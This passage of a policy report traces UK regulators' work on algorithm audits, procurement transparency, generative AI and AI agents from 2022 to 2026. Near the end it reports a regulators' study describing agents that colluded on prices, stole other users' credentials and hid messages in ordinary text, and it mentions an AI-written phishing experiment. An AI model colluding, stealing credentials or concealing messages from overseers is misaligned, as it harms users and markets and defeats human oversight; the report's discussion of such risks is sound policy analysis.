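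- The ICO said it looked for evidence of external audit or accreditation when it audited an organisation. It had sometimes asked for an independent audit during an investigation.
- The CMA said that anyone designing AI assurance must take account of consumer law, which covers developers as well as the businesses that deal with customers.
- The FCA said firms could use assurance to support compliance, but remained responsible for complying.

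None of the four regulators said it would accept an outside audit as proof of compliance. A firm could therefore learn where an audit might be useful, but not how much weight the regulator would give it in a later investigation.

### New York's hiring-audit law

New York City had already gone much further than the UK regulators. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results. The auditor compares groups' selection rates using the same calculation as the four-fifths rule.

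The Ada Lovelace Institute and the research organisation Data & Society interviewed auditors and other experts about the law. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reports that the researchers could find only around 20 employers in the city that had published an audit. The research ended in January 2024, about six months after the law took effect, so it does not show whether more employers complied later.

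Some employers may have had no duty to publish anything, because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring, a phrase open to wide interpretation. One interviewee blamed the narrow scope on lobbying by large employment companies. Groves also found that the city lacked meaningful ways to enforce the law and that auditors had difficulty getting data.

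Employers do not have to act on the results. An employer whose software failed the four-fifths rule could publish the result and keep using the software, but might still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The law gave auditors a standard test, and some auditors said it had led companies to adopt better practices more widely. This gives H3 some support, but a clear test did not by itself produce many audits. New York's experience also supports the respondent who asked why firms would pay for audits without regulatory oversight. The UK regulators are in a somewhat different position because they already enforce broad laws with large penalties. A firm might buy an audit to reduce its risk under those laws even if no rule required one.

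### Who would do the auditing

More demand would not necessarily attract the kind of auditor the regulators hoped for. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) examined the audit provisions of the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits. It also covers how audit firms advertised their services and what companies had said in consultations.

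They warned that traditional auditors might reduce algorithm auditing to a standard product, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines might weaken it further. Researchers' more ambitious methods could then disappear. This is a forecast, made while both regimes were new, but it makes the earlier fears about the Big Four more concrete.

Accreditation could make the problem better or worse. An official mark of quality could help a small firm compete with a famous one, but the small firm would find it harder to afford. The regulators suggested combining accreditation with openness about how auditors work, which would at least let outsiders see whether an audit was superficial.

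### Government policy in 2025 and 2026

The UK government took up the question of accreditation in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025). It counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and estimated that they added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But third-party providers made up a fairly small part of this market, and the quality of what they sold was unclear. The government cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

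It considered three ways to raise quality:

- **Professionalisation** would mean certifying or registering individual practitioners who had the right skills.
- **Process certification** would give a quality mark to a particular procedure, such as a bias audit.
- **Accreditation** would confirm that a whole firm was competent.

The government chose to start with professionalisation. It judged the market too immature to benefit fully from the other two, because relevant standards were few and still developing. Certifying a procedure too early could give the impression that experts agreed on it when they did not, and could make it harder to change. Certification could also be too slow and expensive for small firms. In cybersecurity, it took six months to a year on average under one international scheme.

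This was more cautious than H5, although the government did not rule out accreditation later. The UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, was already running a pilot for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. UKAS has since described the pilot as a global project that is still in progress. Certification against this standard is closest to a governance audit, so it does not show that a particular algorithm is fair or accurate.

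In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to develop the new profession, as Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported. Its initial term is one year. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, it is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that assurance providers need from clients. BCS leads it, and the other founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute. None of the four DRCF regulators is a founding member, but the consortium also has observers, whom BCS did not name.

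The members still have to settle basic questions, including whether practitioners should be certified or registered, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. *One year on* (2026), the technology trade association techUK's programme for a September 2026 event, describes the code and the skills framework as still under way. The government had promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026, but the September event was to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests a delay.

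By then Andy Burnham was prime minister. He took office in July 2026 and spread responsibility for technology policy across several departments, according to Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026). In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement on AI safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law.

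A general duty on UK firms to commission outside audits is therefore unlikely to come soon. Demand for audits may grow without one, because investors, insurers and corporate buyers increasingly ask for evidence that AI systems are well governed, according to techUK. But techUK represents the industry, and it gave no figures for how many insist on an independent audit.

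## Later projects on procurement, regulators' expertise and generative AI

In September 2022 the DRCF described three algorithm projects for 2022/23. One concerned outside auditors and led to the interviews with assurance providers. In the second, the regulators would study how organisations buy algorithmic systems, and in the third they would share lessons on how to audit such systems. They promised to publish something from the last two in early 2023.

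### What vendors and buyers tell each other

The first of the 2022 papers concluded that buyers often know little about the systems they use. To learn more about how organisations buy such systems, the regulators held two workshops with vendors and buyers in autumn 2022. The DRCF's *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems* reports 23 participants, while the DRCF web page for the paper, dated 28 March 2023, reports 22, and neither gives the number of buyers.

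The regulators found no single approach to transparency, partly because "buying an algorithm" can mean several things. A buyer may buy a finished product, send data to a vendor's model and receive results, or build a system with the vendor's tools. Some buy only a dataset to train their own model, and others use free open-source software. For finished products, vendors tended to rely on marketing material, technical documents and user guides. For bespoke work, they might also arrange calls, and some offered training.

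Vendors sometimes checked their customers too. They might refuse to supply certain industries or countries, or include a way to switch off the service if a buyer abused it.

After the sale, support was mostly remote, such as updated documents or help through online chat. Few participants described training for the people who would use the system. Participants gave mixed answers on whether vendors kept monitoring it, which matters because a machine learning model can become less accurate as the world changes, known as drift.

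Some buyers struggled to recognise that a product contained an algorithm. Vendors reported that procurement teams had asked them, "Does this solution contain an algorithm?" Other vendors received standard questionnaires full of questions they considered irrelevant, and answering them took up more of a small vendor's time than a large one's.

Vendors can easily impress such buyers with a selective statistic. Suppose a vendor tests a hate speech filter on 1,000 posts, of which 50 are hateful. The filter catches 10 of the hateful posts and wrongly flags none of the other 950, so it classifies 960 posts correctly. The vendor can truthfully advertise 96% accuracy, even though the filter misses 80% of the hateful posts.

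Some vendors complained that their competitors won contracts by quoting only their most favourable figure. The regulators described other ways to make a product look better than it is, such as testing age-checking software on photographs taken in ideal conditions, or leaving out groups of people whom the software classifies badly. The vendors had an interest in criticising their rivals, and the paper cites no specific case, so it does not show how common the practice is.

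Vendors also admitted that they limited what they told buyers, because a buyer with enough technical detail might rebuild the product. The regulators accepted that some secrecy was legitimate and warned that exchanging sensitive information with competitors could break competition law.

### Remedies and a critic

Both sides seemed to agree that some standard minimum of information would help. The regulators pointed to several models for it:

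- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was developing a standard with testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems.
- The UK government had a template for public bodies to record how they develop and use algorithms, including the training data and common risks.
- Some developers publish "model cards", which report how a model performs in different settings. A card for speech-to-text software might compare its results in a clinic with its results where many speakers have English as a second language.

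Several vendors and buyers also wanted independent audits, which would give buyers comparable figures. The regulators asked who would pay for the audits and who would require them, but did not answer either question. They noted that a vendor has little reason to buy an audit if its competitors do not.

A model card would reveal the weakness of the hate speech filter in the example above if it included the share of hateful posts caught. But the vendor writes the card, and the buyer still has to know which figure to look for. The regulators heard this objection to standard metrics in the workshops, and more disclosure alone does not resolve it.

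Albert Sanchez-Graells argued in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* that the findings called for much stronger policy. He objected that the regulators reported buyers' ignorance as if it were normal and saw no need to intervene. He also distrusted the remedies, because the AI industry would help write the standards auditors used to judge its products.

Sanchez-Graells focused mainly on public bodies. He wanted an Act of Parliament to set minimum requirements for them, including impact assessments, and a new "AI in the Public Sector Authority" to enforce those requirements. Until public bodies had enough expertise, the authority would have to approve every project to develop, buy or use AI in the public sector.

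He cautioned that the evidence was qualitative and came from a small sample, and that the paper does not make clear whether any of the buyers were public bodies. He inferred from the public sector's shortage of digital skills that public bodies were no better informed. The inference is plausible, but two workshops are too little evidence to justify an authority with a veto over every public AI project. His point about standards does not depend on the sample, and some academics had raised a similar worry with the regulators before the 2022 audit paper.

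The regulators said they would continue to explore the themes of the research in 2023/24. A month later, they published three aims for that year's algorithms project, which did not include procurement.

### The regulators' technical teams

For the project on their own expertise, the regulators planned a series of internal workshops to compare audit methods and discuss what skills and resources each one needed. The DRCF promised a summary in early 2023. The closest thing to that summary seems to be an article it published on 13 September 2023, which describes the regulators' teams and past cases but does not mention the workshops or explain which methods had worked.

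The teams were as follows:

- The ICO had an AI and data science team, which advised on policy and supported audits and investigations.
- The CMA had a Data, Technology and Analytics unit, which provided technical support during investigations.
- Ofcom employed close to 50 experts in data science and machine learning, split between its Data Innovation Hub and its Trust and Safety Technology teams.
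- The FCA had set up data science units across the organisation to analyse risk, prioritise cases and automate processes.

Only Ofcom said how many staff it had, so we cannot compare the four regulators from the article. The FCA's units, as the article describes them, mainly used data science for the regulator's own work, which is a different skill from inspecting a company's algorithm. But the FCA had experience supervising algorithmic trading and had published a review of it.

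Ofcom's trials came closest to the auditing that the project was meant to improve. Its staff had recently tried out a method for assessing models that estimate a person's age. They had also built machine learning models to help them understand how well technologies such as content moderation systems work. A regulator that can test such products itself does not have to rely on test photographs chosen by the vendor. However, the article gives neither the method nor the results, so buyers and other regulators could not learn from the trial.

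The DRCF's *2023/24 Workplan* (2023) addressed the skills shortage mainly through recruitment. The regulators planned to run joint campaigns to attract staff, rotate graduates between their organisations and arrange secondments. They also planned a network with similar bodies in Australia, Ireland and the Netherlands, which the DRCF launched in June 2023.

Pairs of regulators took on some of the subjects from the 2022 papers. The ICO and the CMA were to publish a joint position on harmful choice architecture, and Ofcom and the ICO would continue to work together on age checks and other safety technologies.

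### From GPT-3 to generative AI

Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to a user's prompt. The DRCF's 2022 paper on benefits and harms covered it in scattered examples, not under its own heading. In their final takeaway, the regulators named GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, as one of the recent innovations that had left gaps in their knowledge.

They gave more space to deepfakes, which falsely show people saying or doing things. They feared that deepfakes would damage reputations and lead people to stop trusting genuine recordings, including those used as evidence in court.

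They also described an experiment with AI-written phishing emails, which fraudsters use to extract information or money. Researchers at Singapore's Government Technology Agency used a language model and other commercially available AI tools to write emails suited to their colleagues' backgrounds and personalities. The researchers were impressed by how many colleagues clicked, compared with emails written by people, but the DRCF gave no figures. The experiment involved a single organisation, so it is better evidence that such an attack is possible than of how much more effective it would be.

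OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months after the paper came out. In their April 2023 workplan, the regulators gave the algorithms project three aims: to agree on the meaning of principles such as fairness, to study new risks including those of generative AI, and to research outside auditors. They also planned to support the government as it developed its framework for regulating AI.

The workplan called the project "Supporting effective governance of algorithmic systems", but the DRCF's *Algorithmic Processing* (2023), a project page published the same day, kept the old title. The forum still had an algorithmic processing team in July 2023, but by the following summer it was writing about "AI assurance". The vocabulary changed over about a year, with no clear starting date.

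### Joint work and separate work

In June 2023, policy, technical and economic staff from the four regulators held a workshop on generative AI. The DRCF's *Maximising the benefits of Generative AI for the digital economy* (2023) reports their view that many of the risks resembled those of older systems but could be more severe. They said that generative AI was already subject to regulation in the UK. For example, data protection law applies when a developer trains a model on personal data, and a firm must not mislead its customers, whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

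Most of the substantial work at that point belonged to individual regulators:

- The CMA was reviewing the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products depend. It wanted to know whether the market was competitive enough, and whether the cost of computing power and data kept new firms out.
- The ICO had published a set of data protection questions for developers.
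- Ofcom was monitoring the use of these tools to create illegal material. It had also surveyed internet users, of whom 58% said they were worried about generative AI's future impact on society and 9% disagreed.
- The FCA was analysing responses to a discussion paper on AI from the previous year.

This division exists because the forum lacks powers, and only an individual regulator can open a market review or demand information. The regulators jointly contributed the workshop, a common position on existing law and seven questions for further analysis, such as how well regulated firms understood the rules that already applied to them. The DRCF invited comments, and CREATe (2023), a research centre that studies technology regulation, replied that regulators would need to engage actively with evidence on the technology's many effects.

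The DRCF then talked to firms that were using generative AI. Its *New article* (2024) announced the findings of a workshop on how firms used it, what risks they saw and how policymakers could help.

In 2023 the regulators suggested that they could also use generative AI themselves, to summarise large sets of documents or direct the public to the right guidance, though they would probably have to run their own private models. All four have since given staff AI productivity tools, according to the DRCF, and they examine new tools together in regular sessions. SCL's *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI* (2026) reports that one focus of this work is identifying harmful online design patterns.

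### Advice for innovators

Respondents to the 2022 call for input repeatedly asked the DRCF to explain what the different regimes required of them. More than one suggested joint guidance, especially where the rules seemed to conflict. According to its 2022/23 annual report, the DRCF had secured government money to research an advice service run by several regulators. Under the 2023/24 workplan, the regulators would design and pilot the service for firms whose products more than one of them regulated.

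Some respondents had also wanted a single place where the public could report the misuse of an algorithm, so that people would not have to work out which regulator was responsible. The projects listed for 2023/24 included the service for firms but no single place for the public to report misuse.

The DRCF later opened an AI and Digital Hub to which firms could apply. It then added a Thematic Innovation Hub, which examines one subject at a time with a range of participants, starting with agentic AI.

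### AI agents

An AI agent can plan a task and carry it out on a user's behalf, while a standard generative system only answers a request, according to A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI* (2026). In its *Call for Views*, the DRCF asked developers, businesses, lawyers, academics and civil society for comments on agents by 6 November 2025. The hub also held a webinar, policy sessions, and roundtables in London and Edinburgh.

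The DRCF concluded from these discussions that agents work faster than assurance processes, which still move at human speed. Audits of frequently retrained models already go out of date quickly, and an agent can take many actions between checks. It was also unclear who would be liable for an agent's decisions.

MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that firms wanted the regulators to coordinate and to set rules based on outcomes, with different rules for different levels of autonomy. In IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk based approach to agentic AI*, Kathleen McGrath of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership pointed to the sandboxes required by the EU's AI Act and suggested that the DRCF could lead joint experiments that also involved financial, competition and online safety regulators. The DRCF had considered something similar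 in 2022.

On 31 March 2026 the DRCF published a longer study, *The Future of Agentic AI*, which ranks agents by autonomy. Most agents in practical use were at levels 2 and 3, according to PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here*. An example is a customer support tool that sorts requests before passing them to staff. Level 5 agents, which manage resources and improve themselves with minimal human involvement, were still largely theoretical.

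The study also describes agents that fixed prices, stole other users' credentials and hid messages in ordinary text, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). In 2022 the regulators had warned that pricing systems might learn to collude but had given no example. They now had evidence of collusion between agents, but it came from simulations and does not show how often agents would collude in a real market.

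The DRCF published its 2026/27 workplan on 27 April 2026. According to the law firm Ashurst, the programme's subjects include consumers' experiences of emerging technology, consumer robots and new user interfaces. In its *Call for Input*, open until 3 July, the DRCF asked how far consumers should be expected to understand and manage the risks of AI themselves.

By the autumn, technology companies were offering agents, such as Meta's Muse, directly to consumers. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, covers how existing law applies to these personal agents. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the Minister for AI. According to the DRCF (2026), the letter sets out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such products to market. Their position is firmer than in 2022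 and 2023, when the discussion papers on algorithms carried a note that the papers did not indicate any regulator's policy.

The regulators complained in the letter that firms had not consistently approached them early or openly. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, welcomed the letter but pointed out that it was mainly about consumers. He knew of no published government position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf, and feared that technology companies would set the rules if ministers waited.

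Individual regulators continued to act separately. Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO had secured changes to the developers' data practices by early October, when it turned to agents. In late November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for agents in financial services, addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.
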